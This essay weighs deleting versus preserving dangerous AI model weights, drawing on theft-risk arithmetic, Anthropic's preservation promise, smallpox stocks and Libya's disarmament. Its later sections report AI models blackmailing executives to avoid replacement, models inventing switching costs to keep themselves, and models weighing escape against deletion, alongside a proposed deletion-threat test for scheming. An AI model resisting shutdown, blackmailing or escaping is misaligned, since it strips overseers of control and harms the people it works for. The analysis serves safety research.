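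This acceleration does not give a new value for g, because OpenAI's loss can fall through better methods or more spending on computing. Only better methods make the old ability cheaper for others to reproduce.

The fast rate may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research almost at once. This explanation fits the timing and would mean that the fast rate will not last. METR's analysis would have been better if it had included this possibility, though it is hard to test without similar data from other companies.

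Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published some of that data in the form of Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan warns that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which can be a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. A rival could therefore match a deleted model's dangerous ability without matching its loss.

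Faster progress will shorten the time rivals need to match a deleted model if every laboratory has found the same improvements, but lengthen it if OpenAI deletes the model and has kept the improvements secret. The lags that Raschka measured between 2024 and 2026 rise and fall without a clear trend, so they do not show which effect is stronger.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is considering deleting a model that is dangerously good at hacking and cost $500 million to train.

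| Who might have the capability next | Assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | It keeps its code and data and could retrain the model, but promises not to | 5 months if it breaks the promise at once |
| A rival laboratory | It is four months behind | 4 months |
| Anyone, from an open-weight model | Open-weight models are seven months behind on hacking | 7 months |
| A group with $50 million | Training costs fall threefold each year | 2.1 years |
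| A thief | Nobody has stolen a copy | Never |

The rebuild time is four months, because the rival reaches the capability before the group with $50 million does. That group needs more than four months at any value of g from 1.9 to 60, so the large disagreement about training costs doesn't affect the result in this case.

If the rival also agreed not to build such a model, and both kept their promises, the delay would rise to seven months. If nobody published a comparable open-weight model either, it would rise to 2.1 years, and the company would need to know g accurately only in that case. When others are close behind, a company gains little by deleting its model alone and would gain more by persuading its nearest rival to stop.

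A possible stolen copy lowers the estimate. If there is a 10% chance that a thief already has the weights and can run them, the average delay falls from 4 months to 3.6. That figure averages two possible outcomes, a delay of four months if no thief can run the model and no delay if one can.

The delay also shrinks while the company decides, because its rival keeps working. If the rival is four months behind and the company spends three months investigating, deletion then delays the capability by only one month. OpenAI locked down Internal Model 1's weights on 23 July. If its nearest rival was four months behind that day and kept pace, the rival had a comparable model by late November, and deleting Internal Model 1 in December would not delay the capability by even a week. The danger of keeping a model also falls with time, because a thief has less to gain from an older model, so the shrinking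 delay is not a reason to rush.

Finally, the delay depends on who gets the capability. A rival laboratory might restrict its model to a few hundred careful customers, whereas anybody can download an open-weight model. If the danger comes mainly from criminals, the seven months until the open-weight model may be a better guide to the delay than the four months until the rival's.

### When a short delay is still worth having

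A four-month delay can be useful if somebody is ready to use the time. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first, it gave them time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. If hospitals and banks can fix their worst security flaws in three months, a four-month delay could prevent most of the harm. It helps much less if the danger is an engineered disease and the remedy is a vaccine factory that takes two years to build. Before deleting a model, a company should therefore know what work the delay is for, who will do it and how long it will take. It should also check that the work does not need the model.

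A delay can be valuable even when nobody has a plan, because circumstances change. Iraq's secret nuclear programme ended unfinished in 1991 because Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which no one could have counted on in 1981. A delay can also become worthless, for instance if a rival laboratory makes an unexpected advance the next week.

Some harms, such as fraud or the theft of personal data, build up month by month, so even a delay of a few weeks reduces the total. Delaying a single catastrophe by four months, however, helps a lot if people are safer by the time the capability returns, but little otherwise.

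In all these cases, the right comparison is with what would have happened if the company had kept the model. If the company would otherwise have kept selling it to the public, deletion takes a tool away from attackers for as long as rebuilding takes, but so would withdrawing the model from sale. If the company would otherwise have quarantined the model, deletion gains time only where the quarantine would have failed.

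## Weighing the uses of a kept model against the risk of theft

Someone may still steal a quarantined model, or an insider may run it without permission. A company that deletes the model avoids both risks but gives up everything it could have learned from it. To choose sensibly, the company has to estimate what those lessons are worth and how well it can guard the model.

### What a company can do with a model it has kept

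The most obvious use of a kept model is to find out why it went wrong. METR could do this only partly for Internal Model 1, when it had the model's transcripts but not the model itself.

Researchers can also use a kept model to test detectors of deception. They often work with models they have trained to deceive, because models that started deceiving on their own are much harder to find. A detector that works on the trained models may miss deception that arose without such training. Some detectors read the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it computes an answer. To test these detectors, researchers run the model on tasks where they know it lied and on tasks where it told the truth, record the numbers, and check whether the detector can tell the two apart. They then try tasks the detector has never seen. Transcripts can't be used for this because they contain only the model's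 words, not the numbers the detector reads.

Comparing old models with new ones also requires the old weights. If OpenAI still has GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, it can give it and GPT-6.2 Astra the same honesty test and see which does worse. Old scores are a poor substitute because they don't cover tests invented later.

A model with dangerous skills might also help build defences, as OpenAI hoped when it released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first. But this is a weaker reason to keep the model once the company has a better-behaved one with the same ability, since defenders can use that instead.

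### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model that it releases or that its staff use significantly, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons. Some users are attached to particular models. Researchers still have a lot to learn from old ones. Some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make this less likely. It also thinks, "most speculatively", that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

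The promise costs Anthropic very little because storing a file is cheap. The cost of keeping models available to customers, however, rises roughly in proportion to the number of models, so the company continues to retire them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight Claude models retired between January and November 2026. The company hopes to make past models available again at some point.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it and others can ask for access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic now interviews each model about its preferences before retiring it. When Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, the company gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic does not promise to keep every model available or to give each one a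 newsletter.

Nobody thought Opus 3, from March 2024, was dangerous, and Anthropic considered it its best-aligned model up to then. Its retirement shows that a company can cheaply keep a harmless old model, but it is no guide to keeping a dangerous new one.

The 2025 promise mentions no exceptions. Anthropic added one in January 2026 in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic says there that it will keep the weights "except in extreme cases", such as when a law requires it to delete them, and that it will try to find a way to preserve them if the company ceases to exist. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that the original promise tied the models' survival to the company's.

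Anthropic does not say whether a model that proved extremely dangerous would count as an extreme case. It would be strange to exclude one, because the risk of an epidemic is at least as good a reason for deletion as a court order. But the wording lets the company decide, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had decided wrongly.

The promise also has a gap that may matter more than the exception, because it covers only models that Anthropic has released or put to significant internal use. A research prototype that misbehaved in testing, as Internal Model 1 did at OpenAI, might well fall outside both groups. Anthropic could then delete the models with the worst test results without breaking the promise, although those are the ones investigators would most want to examine.

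### Whether a model could have a claim to be kept

Even people who want companies to keep old weights disagree about whether deletion could wrong a model. Mowshowitz quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who fully supports archiving weights but dismisses the welfare argument as science fiction. Willison describes today's models as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" that companies copy and shut down a billion times a day. Mowshowitz thinks the welfare argument might have some force, and that the other reasons for keeping weights would be good enough without it. Anthropic's constitution calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain".

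Willison's point about copies is strong. If stopping an instance harms a model, companies cause that harm constantly, and deleting one file adds little to it. But deletion rules out any later remedy. If philosophers and scientists agree in 2040 that some models of the 2020s had interests and that companies treated them badly, a company that still has the weights could do something about it.

Asking the model does not settle much. In Anthropic's trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made mostly neutral remarks about its own retirement, but some outside users who raised the subject with the same model got fearful answers. Anthropic concedes that such answers can depend on the context and on whether the model trusts the interviewer.

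A small chance that deletion would wrong the model is enough to justify buying a disk and a safe, but far too little to justify a serious risk that a thief uses the model to kill people. Fortunately, a company can usually respect the model's possible claim without taking that risk, by keeping an encrypted copy that nobody can run. The model may not gain anything from decades in a vault, but the company would still be able to change its decision.

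### Häggström's objection

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Anthropic should never have promised to keep its old models' weights. He accepts the commercial and scientific reasons for keeping them, and he thinks the models' possible welfare deserves some precaution. But he rejects the idea that keeping weights will stop models from resisting replacement. He says that if a company has to choose its policies to avoid provoking an AI, it should not have built that AI.

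Häggström's main objection begins with the tests that companies run before release. He considers this practice close to intellectually bankrupt, partly because a capable model might hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly. Users have also kept finding new abilities in models months after release. He imagines somebody discovering that a Claude model already on sale for some time is extremely good at making biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. He thinks Anthropic must be able to stop such a model at once, and he pictures data centres with petrol in the sprinklers.

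He argues that keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless if the danger is severe enough, because an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out. In that case, he thinks Anthropic ought to break its promise. He also thinks the company should not have made the promise, because such a case is plausible enough to foresee.

Part of this forecast held up well. Häggström set his story about a year ahead, and in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities. But OpenAI reached that view through testing before the release, a practice he had dismissed.

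Quarantine partly answers his worry about escape, because a model cannot copy itself while it is switched off. Another model could still copy it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). A company should therefore keep dangerous weights off any network that its other models can reach.

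One of Häggström's readers suggested that the company hold the weights in a maximum-security building with no outside connection, let safety researchers study the model there for a while, and fix a date for permanent deletion. Another reader compared this with the way governments keep smallpox.

Häggström replied that such storage might well make sense in some circumstances. He thought somebody would have to weigh what researchers could learn against the chance of a theft that led to global catastrophe, and he did not want an earlier promise to distort that judgment.

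That is a reasonable answer. Once Häggström allows that storage is sometimes right, and Anthropic allows that deletion is sometimes right, the remaining dispute is about how much the promise pressures the company to keep its models. The exception for extreme cases formally permits deletion, but Anthropic may find it awkward to use after telling customers, employees and the models themselves that it keeps everything.

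### How well companies guard their weights

The usual standard for the security of model weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Irregular, a security company whose head helped write the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and defined five levels of security. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and level 5 to stop a determined operation by one of the world's most capable states.

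Frontier companies seem to be at about level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them there and says that this level of security would not stop a state. In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most were between finishing level 2 and being solidly at level 3, with perhaps some work on level 4. These are informed guesses, because companies do not publish such ratings. If they are roughly right, a state that badly wanted a particular model could probably steal it.

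However, the ratings describe companies that are using their models. Weights in use have to sit on many machines that answer outside requests, while quarantined weights can sit on one or two disconnected disks. RAND points out in a later report that a company can gather its weights on secured servers, but its methods are spread through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A quarantined model's weights may therefore be the easiest of the company's valuable assets to protect, provided it has found all the copies.

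Security that is good enough today may not be enough later. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers who now lack resources, and proposes a national American programme to reach level 5. Some of the necessary buildings and hardware take years to plan, so a company must start before a dangerous model appears.

Public reports are a poor guide to how often people steal weights, because a company may never notice that someone has copied a file, and has good reasons to keep quiet if it does. Known incidents do show how close intruders can get. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In November 2026 an intruder replaced a model on the servers of Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open-weight models. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that customers spent more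 than two days using a version with its refusals removed. The weights were already public, but an intruder with that much access at a company with secret weights might have been able to steal them. The altered model scored the same as the original on the two ability tests that Prime Intellect ran, so such tests would not have exposed the swap.

A model in use can also be distilled, a risk that quarantine removes. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Xint found in how OpenAI's service condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers transfer one model's hidden reasoning to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

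### Smallpox in two laboratories

Governments have argued for about forty years over whether to keep the smallpox virus. At its height, smallpox killed one person in twelve, according to Medical Xpress (2014). Vaccination ended its natural spread in 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught it and died. She had worked one floor above a laboratory that kept the virus.

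In the mid-1980s WHO, the United Nations health agency, had all known stocks of smallpox virus moved to two laboratories, one in the Soviet Union and one in the United States. In 1996 its governing body, the World Health Assembly, decided that the laboratories should destroy them. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records that in 1999 the Assembly let the laboratories keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest. The Assembly extended the permission in 2002. In 2011 it confirmed that the virus should be destroyed but could not agree on a date, and the temporary permission of 1999 has now lasted 27 years.

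The case for destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus is that a single release could restart the disease and that the research is nearly finished. People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, made by three campaign groups, pointed out that a 2011 review had found little research left to do, yet the programme was not shrinking. In 2024 People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* added that inspectors were still finding things to improve at both laboratories. Gareth Williams, a professor of medicine who wrote a history of smallpox, called for total destruction in 2014.

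The case for keeping the smallpox virus depends on particular uses, which WHO's scientific advisers have judged one at a time. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved. They were divided over whether it was needed for diagnostic tests. Most thought researchers still needed it to develop antiviral drugs, and wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which the United States had approved in 2018. A company could judge the uses of a dangerous model in the same way, which is better than asking whether research in general is valuable.

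Some of the research proved useful in a way that few people can have planned for. Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, spread around the world in 2022, and WHO counted 124,753 confirmed cases by the end of 2024. WHO's member states credited smallpox research with helping in the emergency. The tecovirimat result is weaker than it sounds, because trials against mpox were still going on in 2024 and early data showed resistance in a few patients who needed long treatment.

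Distrust is another obstacle to destruction. When ministers took up the question in 2014, The Independent noted that tension over Ukraine would make the United States and Russia more suspicious that the other might secretly keep some virus. Even honest governments could not promise that they had destroyed everything. In June 2014, 16 forgotten vials turned up in an American facility, and six of them contained live smallpox virus. Emptying the freezers at both official laboratories in 1999 would not have destroyed those vials.

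By 2018, scientists could probably make the smallpox virus. *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments* (Noyce, Lederman and Evans, 2018) reported that a Canadian laboratory and an American company had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. The work took about six months and cost about $100,000, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*. Scientists had thought it infeasible to make such a virus, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* concludes that the same strategy would probably work for smallpox. The team wanted a better smallpox vaccine, but *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found the scientific case for one weak and the business case weaker.

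Both sides can use this result. Destroying the last two stocks would achieve less than it would have in 1999, because it would no longer put smallpox out of reach. Better drugs are also worth more if someone could make the virus anyway. On the other hand, researchers who can build parts of the virus from its published sequence need the original less. WHO forbids anyone to make live smallpox virus and allows only the two official laboratories to hold more than 20% of its DNA.

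In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans to reconsider the question in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO inspected the American laboratory in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

No known outbreak has come from either laboratory in about forty years, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the risk is very low. Even if the chance of a release were 1% every year, there would be a 67% chance of going forty years without one. The record is therefore too short to distinguish a 1% annual risk from a 0.1% risk.

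The smallpox case also shows that deadlines for destruction tend to slip. The laboratories kept the virus whenever the Assembly failed to agree, so each disagreement had the same effect as a vote to keep it. A company that wants its deadline to hold should make deletion the default, and keep the weights past that date only if someone makes a new case for keeping them.

A stored model becomes less dangerous as other models match its capabilities, whereas stored smallpox has become more dangerous because most countries stopped vaccinating decades ago and few younger people are immune. It is therefore easier to justify keeping a model than a virus, and the difference can be roughly estimated.

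### What the risk of theft adds up to

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody steals the weights, and that a theft would do $10 billion of harm in the first year and half as much each year after that, as equally capable models appear. The expected loss in any year is the chance of theft multiplied by the harm a theft would do that year. The last column assumes that better storage makes theft ten times less likely.

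| Year | Harm from a theft | Expected loss at 1% a year | Expected loss at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $5 billion | $50 million | $5 million |
| 3 | $2.5 billion | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| 4 | $1.25 billion | $12.5 million | $1.25 million |
| All later years | Less each year | $12.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Total | | $200 million | $20 million |

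If p is the yearly chance of theft, H the harm in the first year and r the fraction of the harm that remains after each further year, the total is:

L = pH / (1 − r)

With p = 0.01, H = $10 billion and r = 0.5, L is $200 million. (The formula overstates the total by about 1%, because it allows a thief to steal the same model more than once.)

Half of the expected loss from theft falls in the first year, so a company that studies a model for a year and then deletes it has run half the risk of keeping it forever. But the first year is also when study is most useful, because the company is training its next models by similar methods and does not yet know what went wrong. It could lock the model away and study it in three years, when a theft would do much less harm, but by then people would be using several generations of successors that might have the same fault.

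Better storage makes keeping the model easier to justify. At a 1% risk of theft, a year of study has to be worth $100 million to justify keeping the model for that year, which it would be if it had a 10% chance of preventing a $1 billion accident. At a 0.1% risk, a 1% chance of preventing the same accident is enough. Cutting the risk tenfold through better storage saves $180 million in all, far more than a vault costs.

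The total also depends on an assumption about how fast the harm falls. If open-weight models match the dangerous skill after seven months, as they might for hacking, a thief gains very little after that, and the total is well below $200 million. If the harm fell by only a fifth each year, r would be 0.8 and the total would be $500 million. If it never fell, as with smallpox, the total would grow for as long as the company kept the weights, and deletion would eventually be the better choice unless the uses lasted just as long.

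Some reasons to keep a model weaken faster than others. An investigation into the cause of a fault loses most of its value once the company has changed its training methods. Comparisons with later models stay useful for many years, and any moral claim the model may have to being kept does not weaken with time. So there may be good reasons to keep an old model whose weights hardly anyone would bother to steal.

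### When the possible harm has no limit

The calculation puts the harm at $10 billion, but Häggström was worried about something far worse. Suppose one theft in a thousand would lead to a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. At a 1% chance of theft, that possibility adds $1 billion to the expected loss in the first year, ten times the figure in the table. If only one theft in 100,000 would lead to the catastrophe, it adds $10 million. Nobody can tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, and the decision depends on it.

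If the harm has no upper limit, as some people think is true of human extinction, the expected loss from keeping the model is infinite however good the storage is. Minimizing expected loss would then mean deleting every model with any chance of contributing to such a disaster, including many ordinary ones. But if studying a dangerous model has some tiny chance of preventing extinction, the expected loss from deleting it is infinite too, so the calculation gives no guidance on whether to keep it.

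A company in this position has to use judgement, but two questions can help. Could someone who stole the model cause a catastrophe with it directly, or would they also need rare materials and expert help? Does anyone have a specific experiment in mind that needs this model and no safer one? If a thief would need neither materials nor help, and nobody has such an experiment in mind, Häggström is right and the company should delete the weights. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been mainly a danger to the people who would have used it, and an ordinary calculation is probably good enough for a model like that.

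### Storing a model and running it

Running a kept model is much more dangerous than storing it, but the calculation so far has used one constant risk for both. To run the model, staff have to decrypt the weights, give researchers access and let results out of the building. Each step gives a thief or a dishonest employee an opening, and the model itself can act again once it is running.

Suppose the risk of theft is 0.1% a year while the model is stored offline, and the risk of theft or escape is at a rate of 2% a year while it runs on isolated machines. If researchers run it for three months of the first year, the risk is 0.5% for those months and 0.075% for the other nine. The expected loss for the year is then $57.5 million, compared with $10 million if the model had stayed offline. The three months of research would therefore have to be worth about $47.5 million to justify the added risk.

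Some uses require running the model far more than others. A careful team could test a deception detector on it within weeks, using a few machines in a sealed room. Comparing the model with its successors takes a few days now and then, mostly after it has become less attractive to thieves. Using it to find security flaws in thousands of companies' software would take months on many connected machines, and the company keeping the model would have ended the quarantine and returned to restricted use.

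The company should therefore decide which experiments to run before it decides how long to keep the model. A short list of experiments with a completion date would be a good reason to keep Internal Model 1's weights. Without such a list, OpenAI would be guarding them in case the model has interests of its own and for uses that nobody has thought of yet. Those are respectable reasons for keeping Claude Opus 3, but fairly weak ones for keeping a model that a hostile government would want.

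## How the threat of destruction changes behaviour

The estimates so far assume that everyone else behaves the same way whatever the company decides. But people who expect to lose something often hide it or fight for it, and some AI models have done much the same in experiments.

### Whom destruction can punish

People punish for three main reasons: to give wrongdoers what they deserve (retribution), to discourage them and anyone watching from doing wrong (deterrence), and to take away their ability to do harm (incapacitation). Prison, for example, incapacitates a burglar for the length of the sentence.

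Destroying something because of what it could do makes sense only as incapacitation, that is, as a way to remove its ability to cause harm. A fleet in harbour has attacked nobody, so it doesn't deserve punishment, and threatening it won't make it more careful. The same is true of a set of weights on a disk. A company that deletes a model because the model is good at breaking into computers can only be trying to prevent future harm.

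A threat can deter an agent only if the agent can respond to it and the agent's conduct affects whether the threat is carried out. An agent that expects to be destroyed whatever it does has no reason to behave well, and may have a reason to fight.

Rome justified its war as a response to Carthage breaking their treaty. But Rome's demands grew harsher as the Carthaginians tried to make amends. According to many ancient and modern accounts, the Romans feared what the city might do later. If so, no apology could have been enough, because it would not have reduced Carthage's ability to threaten Rome.

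Destroying one target can still deter others. Rome may have destroyed Carthage and Corinth partly to warn other cities around the Mediterranean. A government that orders a company to delete a model may likewise be warning other companies, which can respond to a threat even though the model's weights cannot.

### Why the weaker side may refuse to disarm

War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* summarises his three explanations. Each side may have private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. The sides may be fighting over something they cannot divide, though Fearon thought this was rare. Or one side may be unable to commit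 to keeping the agreement.

The commitment problem, the third explanation, is most severe when the agreement itself shifts the balance of power. A state that gives up its weapons in return for a promise of safety is easier to attack afterwards. The stronger state may have meant its promise, but it can now break it with little risk, and no court can stop it. If the weaker state foresees this, it may prefer to fight while it still can, even though both states would be better off if the promise were kept.

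Once Carthage had disarmed, it had no way to make Rome keep its promise. Rulers in the ancient world often handed over hostages as security for their own promises. In 149 BC only Carthage gave hostages, although Rome's promise was the one in doubt.

### Libya after 2003

Libya took the same risk in 2003. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had secretly bought uranium enrichment equipment and drawings of a bomb from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In March of that year, as the United States and Britain prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached the British about giving up the nuclear programme. Talks were still going on in October, when American and British officials had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy and found thousands of centrifuge parts on board.

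On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The following month, American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In return, the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Western leaders visited Gaddafi.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces fired on them. By mid-March his army was closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. The United Nations Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians, and on 19 March France, Britain and the United States began bombing. NATO soon took over the campaign. The rebels captured Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi in October.

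Within three days of the first bombs falling on Libya, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said the world was learning "a grave lesson" from the crisis. He said Libya's enemies had coaxed it into disarming with talk of security and better relations, and had then attacked it. North Korea's state news agency made the same argument in January 2016, after the country's fourth nuclear test, and added Saddam Hussein as a second example. When the American national security adviser John Bolton proposed Libya as a model for North Korea's disarmament in 2018, North Korean officials reacted so angrily that the planned summit with President Trump nearly collapsed.

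North Korea had already tested two bombs before Gaddafi fell in 2011, so his fall cannot explain why it built them. A government that wants to keep its weapons will also cite any example that supports keeping them. It's doubtful, too, that Gaddafi's programme would have saved him, because Libya was still years from a weapon in 2003 and might never have finished one.

But the North Koreans can have a point even if nobody lied in 2003. The governments that bombed Libya were responding to an uprising nobody had foreseen, and by then all three had different leaders. The leaders who made the bargain could not bind their successors. A company that promises to preserve a model, or to return one it has handed over for safekeeping, has the same problem, because its managers may be gone in five years.

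### Promising a model that it will survive

The weaker party could also be the model itself. A model that is switched off can't respond to anything, but its developer's policy may influence models that are still running, and later models that learn how the company treated earlier ones from news reports in their training data.

*Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, an essay about AI systems with roughly human-level general ability, argues that a misaligned system has little reason to help researchers find faults like its own if this will eventually expose it and lead to its deletion. It can try to escape instead. The essay therefore proposes that developers store every such system and, once people can better judge how much each one helped, reward those that cooperated.

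A simple calculation shows how this could work. Count a successful escape as worth 1 to the model and deletion as worth 0. (The model needs no feelings for this. The numbers only describe which outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about.) If resisting succeeds with probability q, it is worth q on average. If cooperating is worth s, the model resists when:

q > s

If a model is certain to be deleted even if it cooperates, its chance of running again through cooperation, s, is near zero, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of escape is worth taking. If s is 0.2, a model with a 5% chance of escape does better by cooperating.

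This works only if the developer treats cooperative models better than those it catches resisting. The table compares three policies for a model with a 5% chance of escape. It assumes that storage with some chance of running again is worth 0.2.

| Policy | Value of cooperating | Value of resisting | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every misaligned model | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Keep every model | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
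| Keep only models that cooperate | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

Keeping every model barely reduces the gain from resisting, because a model that tries to escape and fails still goes into storage. Anthropic's promise to keep its released models is close to this policy. The promise may be right for other reasons, but by this reasoning it does little to discourage resistance. The third policy discourages resistance much more, but the developer must be willing to delete some models and able to tell which ones cooperated, which is hard when a model deceives well.

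The value of s also depends on the model's goals. The essay concerns systems that a small reward would almost fully satisfy, such as one whose only goal is the highest possible score in its own records. A system whose goal is to control as much as it can would gain far less from any such offer than from a successful escape. Even the essay describes the chance that its policy will ever help as pretty small, but it recommends the policy because storage costs almost nothing.

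The disks that store a model are cheap, but keeping a model with dangerous skills could lead to very large losses, as the estimates for theft showed. One reader of the essay added that a stored copy makes escape easier, because a model could build a helper that takes control and then releases the original. Another reader warned that a future hostile AI might reward the stored model for having helped it.

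### Threatening deletion as a test

In *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, Guive proposes that experimenters truthfully tell a newly trained model that they will soon delete its weights. If the model tries to escape or bargain, that is evidence that it is scheming, which here means manipulating its own training so that it can later gain power for goals its developers never intended. If it accepts deletion, it is probably harmless.

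The idea is clever because ordinary tests reveal little about scheming. A scheming model that expects to be released has good reason to behave like a harmless one until then, and a deadline removes its reason to wait. In the calculation above, the experimenters set s near zero and watch whether the model resists.

Guive gives a 10% chance that the next big step up in size will produce scheming models, and guesses that 55% of schemers and 5% of other models would try to escape. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model that tried to escape is a schemer would be:

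(0.10 × 0.55) / (0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.55

An attempt would therefore raise the probability from 10% to 55%. Accepting deletion would be weaker evidence. If 30% of schemers and 90% of other models accept it, acceptance raises the chance that a model is harmless from 90% to about 96%.

Guive considers several ways the result could mislead. The model might not believe the threat, so the experimenters could sign a contract to pay a third party $10 billion if they fail to delete a model that accepts deletion. A scheming model might accept deletion so that people keep building models like it. A harmless model might try to escape because it is imitating a computer from science fiction, though researchers could check for this by tracing which training texts most influenced the attempt.

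A drawback of the test is that it destroys the models that pass it. Guive suggests splitting a half-trained model into two versions and testing only one, but that still wastes a lot of computing. The test would waste the least if a company had already decided to delete the model. But the company would have to switch the model on and give it a motive to escape, which is dangerous if the model is very good at hacking. Guive replies that a scheming model would get easier chances to escape elsewhere, such as after release to customers. That is reasonable for a model that is going to be released, but a quarantined model would otherwise have no chance to escape.

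The two proposals are more alike than their titles suggest, because both would give a model more to gain from honesty than from escape. Guive would let a model avoid deletion by admitting that it is scheming and agreeing to be studied in exchange for a later reward.

### How models behave when they face replacement

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), in which researchers gave each of 16 models control of an invented company's email. The model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In some versions, the model was instructed to serve American interests, while its replacement would have the opposite aim. In others, the replacement had the same aims but was better. The researchers ran each version 100 times and counted how often the model used blackmail.

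| Model | Replacement with conflicting aims | Replacement with the same aims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 seem to have been protecting the goal in their instructions, since they almost never blackmailed anyone when the replacement shared it. Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail whether or not the replacement shared its goal. Motives other than survival could also lead to harm. In another version, the researchers guaranteed that the model would stay in place but had its company change direction, and every model leaked confidential documents at least some of the time.

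These rates don't predict what a model would do in an ordinary office. The researchers had removed every honest way out and had repeatedly rewritten the scenario to get bad behaviour from two of the Claude models. But suspecting a test seems to have made Claude Opus 4 behave better. When the researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested.

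A year later Anthropic had largely fixed this fault in its own models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. The longer *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the behaviour probably arose because Claude had learned from its training texts, including science fiction, how an AI in a dramatic story behaves, and its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In one related test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

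Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced its average rate of misconduct across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with far less data. But passing one test does not make a model safe in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

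Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for a subtler reaction. They asked 23 models to decide whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model decided every case twice, once as the old system and once as the new one. A model showed bias if it recommended keeping the old system when it played that role but replacing it when it played the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. In the old system's role, they often invented switching costs that they dismissed in the new system's role.

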